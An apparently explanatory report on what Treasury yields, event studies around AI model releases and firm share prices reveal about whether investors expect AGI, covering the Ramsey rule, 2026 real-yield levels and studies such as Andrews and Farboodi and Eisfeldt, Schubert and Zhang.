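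A chance of extinction has almost the same effect on yields as an equal chance of 30% growth, since a bond's promised payment is worth nothing if nobody is alive to collect it. That makes *p* the combined probability of both outcomes. A 50% chance of a smaller boom, in which growth rises to 5% in ten years, adds 0.85 percentage points to the thirty-year yield, slightly more than a 20% chance of 30% growth does. So even proof that yields rose because investors expected faster growth would not show whether they expected AGI.

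Comparing ten-year and thirty-year bond yields gives further evidence of whether investors expect AGI soon. If investors see a 20% chance that explosive growth will begin in five years instead of ten, the thirty-year yield still rises by about 0.7 percentage points, but the ten-year yield rises by 1.6. Ten-year bonds would therefore yield more than thirty-year bonds if investors expected AGI soon, unless they usually demanded a large extra return for lending for longer.

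### Why real yields were high in late 2026

When Chow and colleagues first made their argument in January 2023, they took it as a fact that long-term real rates were low. Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-protected bond in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%, so lenders agreed to get back much less, after inflation, than they lent. US real yields had risen by the end of 2022, but only to 1.6%, and have roughly doubled since.

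| Date | US thirty-year real yield | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Below 0% | Chow and colleagues |
| 2022 average | 0.7% | Chow and colleagues |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | Chow and colleagues |
| December 2025, monthly average | 2.58% | St. Louis Fed |
| April 2026, monthly average | 2.66% | St. Louis Fed |
| 20 August 2026 | 3.02% | Kotok |
| 3 December 2026 | 3.31% | Yicai |

The monthly averages come from the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). Kotok (2026) writes in *The Scott Bessent Trade* that investors had not seen August's 3% level for 25 years. In September the Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.65%, the highest since 2008 (Yang, *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高，需求不及预期*).

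The thirty-year yield rose by 0.73 points between December 2025 and early December 2026. In the worked example, a 20% chance of AGI would add almost exactly that much. But several ordinary causes were also raising yields.

The most visible was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. At the start of December investors were treating a further quarter-point increase in its interest rate as certain, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). Real yields were 2.81% on two-year bonds and 2.93% on ten-year ones, so lenders could already get most of the thirty-year return without taking any view on AGI in the 2040s. Central-bank policy is a good explanation for the two-year yield, but a poor one for the distant future, because its effect on real rates fades as prices and wages adjust. If one treats each yield as the average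 return up to that date, the return for years 11 to 30 is

(30 × 3.31 − 10 × 2.93) / 20 ≈ 3.5%.

Investors were therefore demanding an even higher real return for the years that the Fed influences least.

Inflation can't explain that return either. The gap between ordinary and inflation-protected thirty-year yields was about 2.1 points in early December, compared with 2.24 in Kotok's August calculation, so the rise since August was entirely in real yields. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) attributes September's fall in bond prices, which took the ordinary thirty-year yield to its highest level since 2004, to renewed fear of inflation and a strong early report on the economy. Inflation may still have contributed indirectly, by making investors expect higher interest rates from the Fed.

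Government borrowing may better explain the rise in long-term yields. The US government borrowed about 6% of GDP in the 2025 fiscal year. At the September auction, investors bid for 2.24 times the amount on sale, below the 2.43 average of earlier auctions, and the Treasury had to pay a slightly higher yield than traders had expected just beforehand. But deficits were already large before 2026, so they explain a rise in yields only if investors came to expect even larger ones or became less willing to finance them.

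Spending on data centres increased sharply, and companies sold bonds to pay for part of it. Meta raised $30 billion in a single bond sale in October 2025, more than the $19 billion the Treasury raised in its September auction. A company that buys chips with its own cash can have a similar effect if it would otherwise have kept that cash in bonds.

If borrowing for data centres raised yields, then AI raised them, but through a different mechanism from the Ramsey rule. Firms that expect AI to be profitable want to invest more and compete for savings, even if no household expects to be richer. Buyers of Meta's bonds need only believe that Meta will repay them. Andrews and Farboodi add that good news about AI could temporarily reduce investment if firms delay spending they can't reverse. For example, a company that expects much better chips next year might put off this year's order.

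Higher expected growth probably also explains some of the rise. The cross-country estimates suggest that a half-point increase in investors' long-run growth forecasts would have raised real yields by about a quarter of a point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated how AI affects the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Economists also disagree about how government policy affects the natural rate. Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued that tariffs and other recent fiscal policies were pushing it down strongly.

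Nobody can calculate the probability of AGI from the yield without knowing how much each cause contributed. In the worked example, a thirty-year real yield of 3.31% implies a 9% chance of AGI if the yield would have been 3% without AGI, a 20% chance if it would have been 2.58% (its level in December 2025), and a 40% chance if it would have been 1.6% (its level at the end of 2022). The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied a chance of about 40% for AGI by 2050, though an investor could share the panel's view and still doubt that AGI would bring growth of 30%.

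High probabilities of AGI are harder to reconcile with the yield. Even if the yield would have been zero without AGI, 3.31% implies only a 63% chance of AGI. Ten-year bonds also paid less than thirty-year bonds, which counts against a widespread belief that explosive growth will begin within five years. If the Ramsey rule is right about AGI, yields by late 2026 were too high to support the 2023 claim that investors saw little chance of AGI, but they didn't show that investors thought it likely.

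### Reasons AGI might not raise rates

The Ramsey rule depends on an extra dollar being worth less to richer people, but Philip Trammell has shown that this need not be true if growth brings new goods. For example, a patient who expects AGI to produce an expensive cure for her disease in ten years will save all she can, however rich she expects to be. Chow and colleagues accept that if new goods kept an extra dollar as valuable as it is now, expecting explosive growth would not affect real rates, though the risk of extinction still would. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

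New goods, from smartphones to cancer drugs, appeared throughout the period that Chow and colleagues studied, and real rates still rose with expected growth. The objection holds only if AGI brings a larger proportion of new goods than past growth did. That is plausible if AI mainly speeds up research, but less so if it mainly does existing work more cheaply.

People may also care about their position relative to others. If AGI is going to enrich everyone equally, someone who only wants to keep up with her neighbours gains nothing from spending her savings early. Chow and colleagues concede this point for the extreme case where only relative spending matters. If people care even partly about how much they themselves consume, rapid growth would still raise rates.

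Uncertainty is a more serious problem, because it can make rates fall. Suppose people learn that AGI will make half of them richer, with spending that grows by 6% a year for thirty years, and the other half poorer, with spending that shrinks by 2% a year, but nobody knows which half they will be in. Average spending after thirty years would be 3.3 times today's level, compared with 1.8 times if everyone's spending had grown at 2% a year. Yet with log utility, the thirty-year real rate falls from 3% to 1%. Everyone saves in case they end up in the poorer half, where an extra dollar would be worth much more to them. Economists call this precautionary saving.

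In their original essay, Chow and colleagues replied that inequality would matter less than it seems, because rich people's decisions count for more in financial markets. If a small elite expected great wealth, its members would borrow to spend some of it early, which would push rates up. Chow and colleagues also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

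Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do, but the first reply assumes that they spend much of what they gain. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which an AI boom mainly enriches households that save more as they get wealthier, so the supply of savings grows and interest rates fall. The second reply depends on who owns the machines. If labour's share of income collapsed, as it does in several of the automation models, output could grow by 30% a year while people without capital gained little.

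Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built one model in which expecting AGI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumes that the wealth a household owns when AI arrives determines its share of the income from AI. Households therefore compete to own capital beforehand and accept a lower return on it than on loans. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. In his later paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the safe rate falls because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may end up with less to spend.

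In the later model, AGI lowers yields only slightly at any maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. If that is right, we can infer little from bond yields about whether investors expect AGI, because yields would barely move either way. Which of the two models is better depends largely on whether typical savers expect to share in the gains, and we can't determine that from yields alone.

### Could investors be overlooking AGI?

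The calculations above assume that bond prices reflect a considered view of AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that traders do not think about AGI at all. If he is right, low yields would not be evidence against AGI arriving soon.

Chow and colleagues point out that bond prices can reflect AGI even if households ignore it, as long as professional investors expect it. But those investors would need a great deal of money. Suppose they sold bonds until the real yield reached 6%, while most households still expected ordinary growth. Those households would see a safe 6% as a bargain and buy bonds, pushing the yield back down. The yield would end up somewhere between the two groups' views, depending on how much money each could commit.

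Yudkowsky's claim was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now. Central bankers discuss AI's effect on interest rates, and technology companies sell bonds to pay for data centres. Andrews and Farboodi find that Treasury yields have fallen around the release of major AI models, although the Ramsey rule would suggest that good news about growth raises them. Investors are clearly thinking about AI, but they may still not have considered growth of 30% a year, which no large economy has experienced and hardly any professional forecast includes. A trader who uses official growth forecasts to value a thirty-year bond would leave out AGI even without having judged it unlikely.

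Investors have misjudged long-run interest rates before. Those who bought Britain's fifty-year bond in 2021 at a real yield of −2.4% accepted a certain loss after inflation, and within two years, new buyers could get a much better return. This mistake does not show that anyone could have known better at the time, and the efficient market hypothesis requires only that the price reflected the information available.

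### Could someone who expects AGI profit from it?

The original 2023 essay estimates that if investors are badly underestimating AGI, there is easily $1 trillion to be made in the Treasury market alone. The obvious trade is to sell bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. In the worked example, if other investors come to believe there is a 50% chance of AGI, the price of a promise of $100 falls from $41 to $20. A fund manager who expected this and sold short could then buy back for about half of what she received.

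While she waits, she has to compensate the bond's owner for the 3.31% real return the owner has given up, but she might earn about 2.81% by keeping the proceeds of the sale in two-year bonds. The difference costs her half a percentage point a year before fees, or about 5% over ten years, which is small compared with a possible gain of 50%.

The greater danger is that yields fall before they rise. If a recession took the thirty-year real yield back to 1.6%, the bond would cost the short seller two-thirds more to buy back. She would have to put up more money to keep the trade open, and her clients might withdraw theirs, even if she was right about AGI. Few professional investors can survive a loss like that while they wait for an event in the 2030s. This helps to explain how long-term bonds could stay mispriced for years, although the same explanation applies equally to any other reason for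 expecting yields to change.

The trade has done well since the essay appeared. At the end of 2022, a thirty-year inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment at maturity would have cost about $62 per $100 of that payment, at a yield of 1.6%. In December 2026, with 26 years left and a yield of 3.31%, it would cost about $43, or 31% less after inflation. This gain doesn't show that expectations of AGI raised yields, because the trade would have made the same amount if the cause was government borrowing or the Federal Reserve.

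An investor who shorts government bonds because she expects AGI can profit when other investors come to expect it too, which could be years before it arrives. She would miss that chance only if they all realised at the last moment. The profit could therefore be useful to her even if, as some people argue, money will add little to her life once AGI has made everyone rich or killed everyone. Their argument also supports the case for higher rates, because anyone who thinks money will soon be useless has no reason to lend it to the government for thirty years at 3.31%.

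She can act on that belief without waiting for others to share it, by saving less or borrowing to spend more now. In the worked example, someone who puts the chance of AGI at 50% should want to borrow for thirty years at any fixed real rate below 5.3%. The essay suggested that philanthropists who expected AGI should borrow while rates were low and spend the money on good causes. Borrowing was more attractive in early 2022, when the government's thirty-year real rate was below zero. By December 2026 that rate was 3.31%, and private borrowers had to pay more than the government did. A charity that borrowed would also still owe the money if AGI never came.

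## How do bond prices react to new AI models?

Bond yields respond to everything that affects saving and borrowing, so it is hard to infer expectations of AGI from their level. An event study addresses this by comparing price changes around chosen dates with changes on other dates. If yields move unusually whenever a lab releases a major AI model, investors are probably learning something from the releases.

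The best-known study of this kind is by Andrews and Farboodi, who found falling yields where the Ramsey rule predicts rising ones.

### Thirty releases

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the drop.

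Most of the fall begins 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain this, since outsiders often see a model early. METR, for example, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measured changes over windows of 15 and 30 trading days (about three and six weeks) on either side of each release.

A 10-basis-point fall in yield raises the price of a twenty-year bond with a single payment by about 2%. Anyone who could predict releases three weeks ahead could have earned that repeatedly by buying bonds before each one. In an efficient market, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over time. So either AI kept surprising investors in the same direction, or part of the result is luck.

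### Could chance explain the fall?

To test whether chance could explain the changes in yields around AI model releases, Andrews and Farboodi randomly picked 30 trading days, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured how yields moved around those placebo dates. They repeated this 5,000 times. If the placebo dates rarely produce changes as extreme as those around the real releases, chance is a poor explanation for the real changes.

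They also corrected for having tested many bonds, since one might move sharply by chance. The corrected p-value is the probability that at least one bond would show a result this extreme or more if releases had no effect. It was 0.039 for the 15-day windows and 0.132 for the 30-day ones, so only the shorter window gives a significant result by the usual standard of 0.05. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for the choice between two windows raises it to 0.078.

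The placebo test assumes that release dates within a year are random, but laboratories may time their releases in response to one another. A second test keeps the real pattern of dates and shifts the series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test requires data from long after each release, so it covers only 22 of the 30 dates, and its results are weaker.

| Releases | Trading days each side | Corrected p-value, placebo dates | Corrected p-value, shifted yields |
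|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AGI forecasts nearer | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought AGI forecasts nearer | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AGI forecasts back | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that pushed AGI forecasts back | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The lower rows divide the releases by whether the median forecast on a Metaculus question moved earlier or later around each release. Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events, and this question is about when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where it moved earlier.

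A significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ, so a more direct test ranks releases by how far the forecast moved and compares that with their ranking by how far yields moved. In the 15-day windows the two rankings are related, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all the bonds. In the 30-day windows the relationship is not statistically significant (p = 0.441).

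If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. In another Metaculus question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040. Their estimate rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters have since put the probability above 95%, so it only weakly supports the suggestion.

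### Crowded windows

The windows around the 30 releases overlap. Each lasts 31 trading days, for a total of 930, but the whole period contains only about 800. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, including three within a week that November. The statistical model splits each day's change among the releases whose windows cover it, on the assumption that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. This is a reasonable way to handle the overlap, but the study still has far fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence.

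Long windows also include other news. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 less than two weeks after President Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs in April 2025. Leaving out any one date changes the results little, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes them statistically insignificant. The fall around the 17 releases remains after controlling for economic surprises, share-price volatility and the tone of the news. For long-term bonds, it also remains when the placebo dates are all days of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

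Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, repeated the test with three-day windows because they thought the longer ones were too exposed to unrelated news. They found that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 1.32 basis points a day inside the windows, or about 4 basis points per release. The result is significant only at the 10% level. They also corrected the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to December 2024, seven weeks earlier than the date in the original list.

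The short windows make it less likely that unrelated news produced the whole fall. The results from these windows also suggest an effect smaller than 10 basis points, unless most of the news leaks before the release.

### Open and closed models

The four laboratories in the main study mostly keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the company. Other developers, including Meta and China's DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones between late 2022 and August 2025.

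The thirty-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. Across both kinds, the effect was close to zero. The rise is less certain than the fall, because in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. The difference between the two kinds is better supported, with a p-value below 0.01.

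Björkegren also divided the releases by the model's quality, its distance from the best model at the time, its country of origin and the change in the Metaculus forecast. None of these mattered much. With five ways of dividing the data, one might look striking by chance, but a p-value below 0.01 stays below 0.05 when multiplied by five to correct for this.

His result on forecasts conflicts with the main study, in which forecasts separate the releases that moved yields from those that did not. The two samples differ. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, they found the same pattern, though with less statistical significance. There are too few releases to be confident in either way of dividing them.

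If the open-versus-closed difference is real, yields are responding to more than what AI can do, because the technology is much the same in both cases. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more firms build their own AI systems, and these firms would need to borrow, whereas the big technology companies can pay for much of their investment themselves. Investors may also expect the gains from open models to reach different people.

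### Do falling yields mean lower growth?

Under the Ramsey rule, lower real yields mean that investors expect less growth or see less risk of an event that would make money worthless, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi estimated that the average AI model release lowered real interest rates for the period beyond ten years ahead by about 0.098 percentage points. If people's dislike of uneven spending (*θ* in the rule) is 2, a fall in expected growth of 0.049 percentage points a year (0.098 / 2) would explain this. So would a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the annual probability of such an event, or a mixture of the two.

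Ordinary long-term Treasury bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones around model releases. A change in the odds of extreme outcomes cannot explain this difference. If money becomes worthless, an ordinary bond and an inflation-protected one due on the same day both lose everything, so a change in that risk should move their prices in the same proportion. The difference suggests that investors also lowered their forecasts of inflation.

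Over 30 releases, the estimates add up to a fall of 1.47 points in the annual growth investors expect, or of 2.93 points in the annual risk they expect. An investor who expected 2% growth before ChatGPT would now expect about 0.5%, while the median economist forecasts 2.5%. The fall in risk is also hard to believe. A yearly risk of 2.93% would add that much to the real interest rate, but the thirty-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without the risk investors would have had to accept a return of about −1.3%. However, the totals assume that investors never reversed these changes between releases, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

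Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation of how bond prices react to new AI models. Their July 2025 paper, *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied releases from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that new models might have made investors more pessimistic about growth. The next version was titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and the blog Marginal Revolution answered that question with the single word "No" when it covered the paper. The 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI. It treats lower expected growth as only one possible reason for those movements.

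Greater uncertainty could also lower yields by making people save more. The study finds little sign of this. Uncertainty about long-run growth should lower distant interest rates more than nearer ones, but both fell by about the same amount. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the asset manager PIMCO, suggests that households save more because they fear for their own jobs. The study's test does not rule this out, because it concerns only uncertainty about the whole economy, and fears about jobs could increase even if everyone agreed on how fast the economy would grow.

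### Gains that go to shareholders

Bond yields could fall even as expected growth rises if AI mainly enriches people who own risky assets, as in Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. Blockworks explains that workers who depend on their wages and have no access to those assets would then put more into safe savings.

Suppose that shareholders and workers each do half of the economy's spending. AI news leads shareholders to expect their spending to grow by 15% a year and workers to expect theirs to shrink by 1%. Total spending would then grow by 7% in the first year. But if only workers buy safe bonds, their expectations set the interest rate. With log utility and impatience of 1% a year, the rate falls from 3% to zero if workers had previously expected their spending to grow by 2%.

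This works only if something stops shareholders from borrowing heavily at zero interest to spend their gains early. Lenders might refuse uncertain future profits as collateral, or shareholders might think their gains too risky to borrow against.

The model correctly predicts that yields fall, but it may understate how far. It predicts only a slight fall, whereas 30 falls of several basis points each would add up to a large one. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, fits less well because it predicts that interest rates rise.

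Caballero's model, in which extra saving by rich shareholders lowers interest rates, does not require anyone to become poorer.

If releases made shareholders richer, share prices should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, which supplies chips to several of the laboratories. This is only weak evidence against both explanations, because share prices are volatile. If the S&P 500 typically moves by 1% a day, the average change across even 30 separate windows of 61 trading days would often exceed 1% by chance. The test could easily miss a gain of 1% or 2%, especially since the windows overlap.

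### Safer government debt

A government repays its debt from future taxes minus future spending, so faster growth may make the debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) estimates the effect using figures from the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity grows by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so most of the extra revenue is available to repay the debt.

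They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of its $32.1 trillion market value. Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, though the article also gives a figure of 101 for what appears to be the same scenario. An extra 0.5 percentage points of growth would hold the debt to about 124% of GDP in 2055, compared with 172% in the CBO's forecast.

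If the figure of 70 is right, investors would need to raise their growth forecasts only slightly to produce the observed falls in yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window, averaged over 17 model releases. An increase of about 0.01 points in expected annual growth per release would be enough to explain that fall. Over 30 releases, the increases would add up to 0.3 points, which is within the range of mainstream forecasts of AI's effect and much easier to believe than a loss of 1.47 points.

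However, the calculation rests on strong assumptions. Taxes minus non-interest spending over the next thirty years have a present value of negative $12.5 trillion, so the whole value of the debt depends on what the government does after 2055. Congress might also give away the extra revenue, as it did when it used the surpluses of the late 1990s to cut taxes in 2001 and 2003. And if AI moves income from wages to more lightly taxed capital, revenue will rise by less than the CBO's figures imply.

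Credit default swaps offer a more direct test of whether investors think a government's debt has become safer. A swap pays out if the borrower fails to repay, so its price should drop when default seems less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year swaps on US debt around AI model releases, even though five-year Treasury yields fell.

This is good evidence against a fall in the risk of outright default within five years, but weaker evidence against the wider argument, in which much of the benefit comes from sources other than lower default risk. Of the 101 basis points, Kung, Lustig and Paron attribute 39 to lower expected inflation, 44 to a smaller term premium (the extra return investors demand for lending for longer) and 17 to the value investors place on holding an especially safe and easily sold asset. Lower expected inflation cannot directly explain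 why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell, but the other two could.

Some evidence suggests that a lower term premium explains part of the fall in yields. Using a Federal Reserve staff model, PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to the premium. Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the natural rate of interest, which excludes the term premium, fell by 0.3 to 0.5 basis points a day in their AI windows, while the ten-year real yield fell by 1.29 basis points a day. If most of the fall is in the premium, investors changed their views on future growth much less than the Ramsey rule, taken literally, implies.

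### Falling around releases, rising over 2026

The thirty-year real yield rose by almost three-quarters of a percentage point between December 2025 and early December 2026. Yields can fall around model releases and still rise over a year, because most days are not near one. In Christensen and Rudebusch's data, which run from January 2020 to September 2025, the ten-year Treasury yield changed as follows.

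| Days | Number | Average daily change (basis points) | Total change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within three-day windows around AI releases | 75 | −1.32 | −1.0 |
| All others | 1,356 | +0.24 | +3.3 |

PIMCO found a similar pattern in a measure of real interest rates five to ten years ahead. The measure had risen by about one percentage point overall since January 2023, despite falling by a total of about one point on 43 days when AI models were released. PIMCO sells bond funds and describes AI as good for bonds, but researchers who don't sell investments found similar results.

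Much of the news that raised yields in 2026 had little to do with AI models. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after the US-Iran war began. Government deficits, Federal Reserve policy and company borrowing probably added to the rise. In early July, for example, Axios' *The bond market's new bet on interest rates* (2026) mentioned reports that Amazon was planning a $25 billion bond sale.

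AI may therefore push yields up on some days and down on others. Investors learn what a new model can do when it is released, but they learn how much AI companies will borrow when those companies sell bonds or raise their data-centre budgets. A study of release dates would capture the first effect and mostly miss the second. In June, Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributed part of the year's rise in Treasury yields to the wave of company bonds. A Reuters columnist went further, arguing that investors might finally be adjusting long-term yields to AI spending plans and their economic consequences.

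AI companies' borrowing is large but much smaller than the government's. The Dallas Fed (2026) cited forecasts that financially strong AI-related companies would issue about $300 billion in bonds during the year. Because many of these bonds are long-term, they could expose investors to as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, about an eighth of the risk that the Treasury's own sales would add. AI companies have paid a growing margin over Treasury yields since autumn 2025, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). That makes their bonds a weaker substitute for Treasuries, so each further sale should raise the government's borrowing costs by less.

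Other event studies have not explained the longer rise in real rates either. Christensen and Rudebusch found that 52 pieces of budget news explained only about a fifth of the increase in the natural rate from its low point in 2020 or 2021, and that yields fell around Federal Reserve meetings. Investors may learn about deficits and AI gradually, from company reports and their own use of the products. If so, studying specific dates would miss part of the effect.

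Their data end in September 2025 and Andrews and Farboodi's end in December, so neither study shows whether yields also fell around 2026 releases such as GPT-6 Astra. If yields did fall around those releases, other forces must have raised them by more than their net rise over the year.

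## Which share prices respond to AI news?

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around AI releases. But an index can stay flat while the share prices within it move. If AI news adds 5% to the value of half the market and takes 5% off the other half, the index does not change. Comparing firms may therefore show which ones investors expect to gain or lose from AI.

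### Firms whose staff could use ChatGPT

The best-known comparison is by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, which they revised in January 2026. They began with a database of the 19,265 tasks that make up 923 American occupations, and had an OpenAI model score each task. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT would at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on ChatGPT, and 0 otherwise. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, and a firm's exposure is the average across its staff:

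firm's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of staff × occupation's exposure).

Suppose six of an accountant's 20 tasks score 1, four score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The occupation's exposure is (6 + 2) / 20, or 40%. If cleaners' tasks all score 0, a firm that employs equal numbers of accountants and cleaners has an exposure of 20%. The average across 2,518 listed US firms was 35%. IBM ranked highest among the largest companies, while Starbucks, McDonald's and Walmart were near the bottom.

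Eisfeldt and colleagues then sorted the firms into five groups by exposure and calculated the return from buying the most exposed group and selling the least exposed short. After adjusting for market movements, the most exposed firms beat the least exposed by 0.44 percentage points a day on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, 30 November 2022, and over the next ten trading days, a total of almost 5%. The gap had not been growing beforehand and did not close afterwards. It widened again in March 2023, shortly before the release of GPT-4. Gregor Schubert, one of the three economists, said in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026) that such releases eventually become priced in.

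Exposure raised a firm's value more if the firm also had plenty of its own data, which new competitors can't easily copy. The effect on share prices was 75% larger when the exposure came entirely from core tasks, which are a job's main duties (for a proofreader, correcting text). Exposure through supplemental tasks, such as taking notes, was worth less to shareholders. Employers also cut job advertisements most for occupations with exposed core tasks. Investors therefore seem to have expected firms to gain mainly by replacing labour.

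In the first version of their paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues reported that publishing and computing shares rose after ChatGPT's release, while finance and transport shares fell. Within finance, firms more exposed to AI did better than less exposed ones. In property and rental businesses, the more exposed firms did worse, possibly because investors expected new competitors to use AI against them.

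Other news could explain part of the gap. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and technology shares jumped. Eisfeldt and colleagues found a gap of 0.38 points a day even after excluding technology firms and adjusting for five common influences on share prices, so a rally in technology shares does not fully explain it. But this evidence comes from one event, and other news that favoured office-based firms in those two weeks would produce the same pattern.

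A 5% gap could arise even if investors expected no more from AI than an ordinary chatbot could deliver. Exposure was about 18 percentage points higher in the top group than in the bottom one. If a typical firm's wage bill is three times its profit, a 1.7% saving on wages raises profit by 5%. To save that much, AI would have to cut the labour cost of the additional exposed tasks by about 9%, a third of the 27% saving in the early experiments that Acemoglu used. This assumes that the firm keeps all the savings. If competition forced it to pass half of them on to customers, the required cut would double but still be below 27%.

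### Following actual AI use

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures firms' exposure to AI using records of AI use instead of lists of tasks. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. A firm's exposure is how strongly its share price moved with weekly growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the five days around releases by leading AI developers, shares in the most exposed fifth of firms returned 1.7 percentage points more than shares in the least exposed fifth. After adjustment for common influences on share prices, the gap was 0.9 points and significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had less effect.

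The exposed firms also did better in ordinary weeks. Over the whole period, they gained 0.6 percentage points a week more than the least exposed, or about 37% a year compounded. As with the repeated falls in bond yields around releases, either AI kept surprising investors in the same direction or the period was unusual.

The two studies have conflicting results for analytical work. In the ChatGPT study, analytical occupations had high exposure, and firms with many analytical workers gained. Borri and colleagues found that analytical occupations were concentrated in firms whose shares did less well as AI use grew, while jobs built on communication and persuasion were concentrated in firms that did better. Investors may have expected AI to help analysts in 2022 but to compete with them by 2026. The two studies may also be measuring different things. The newer measure picks up anything else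 that moved share prices in the same weeks, and task-based measures explain less than 2% of its variation across occupations.

### Chip makers and DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (chunks of text), compared with $60 for OpenAI's nearest equivalent. It put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, while estimates for Meta's largest model at the time were about $170 million.

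Chip shares fell a week after the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with the market reaction to Kimi K3, another Chinese model, released in July 2026.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
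| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI laboratory) | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI laboratory) | – | −35.1% |

Nvidia's fall is consistent with investors believing that AI companies would need fewer chips than previously assumed. It doesn't suggest that investors had become more doubtful about AI, since someone who concluded from DeepSeek's work that AGI would be cheaper to build and so arrive sooner could have sold Nvidia for the same reason. Companies that might use AI seem to have benefited. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that US firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to firms with low exposure.

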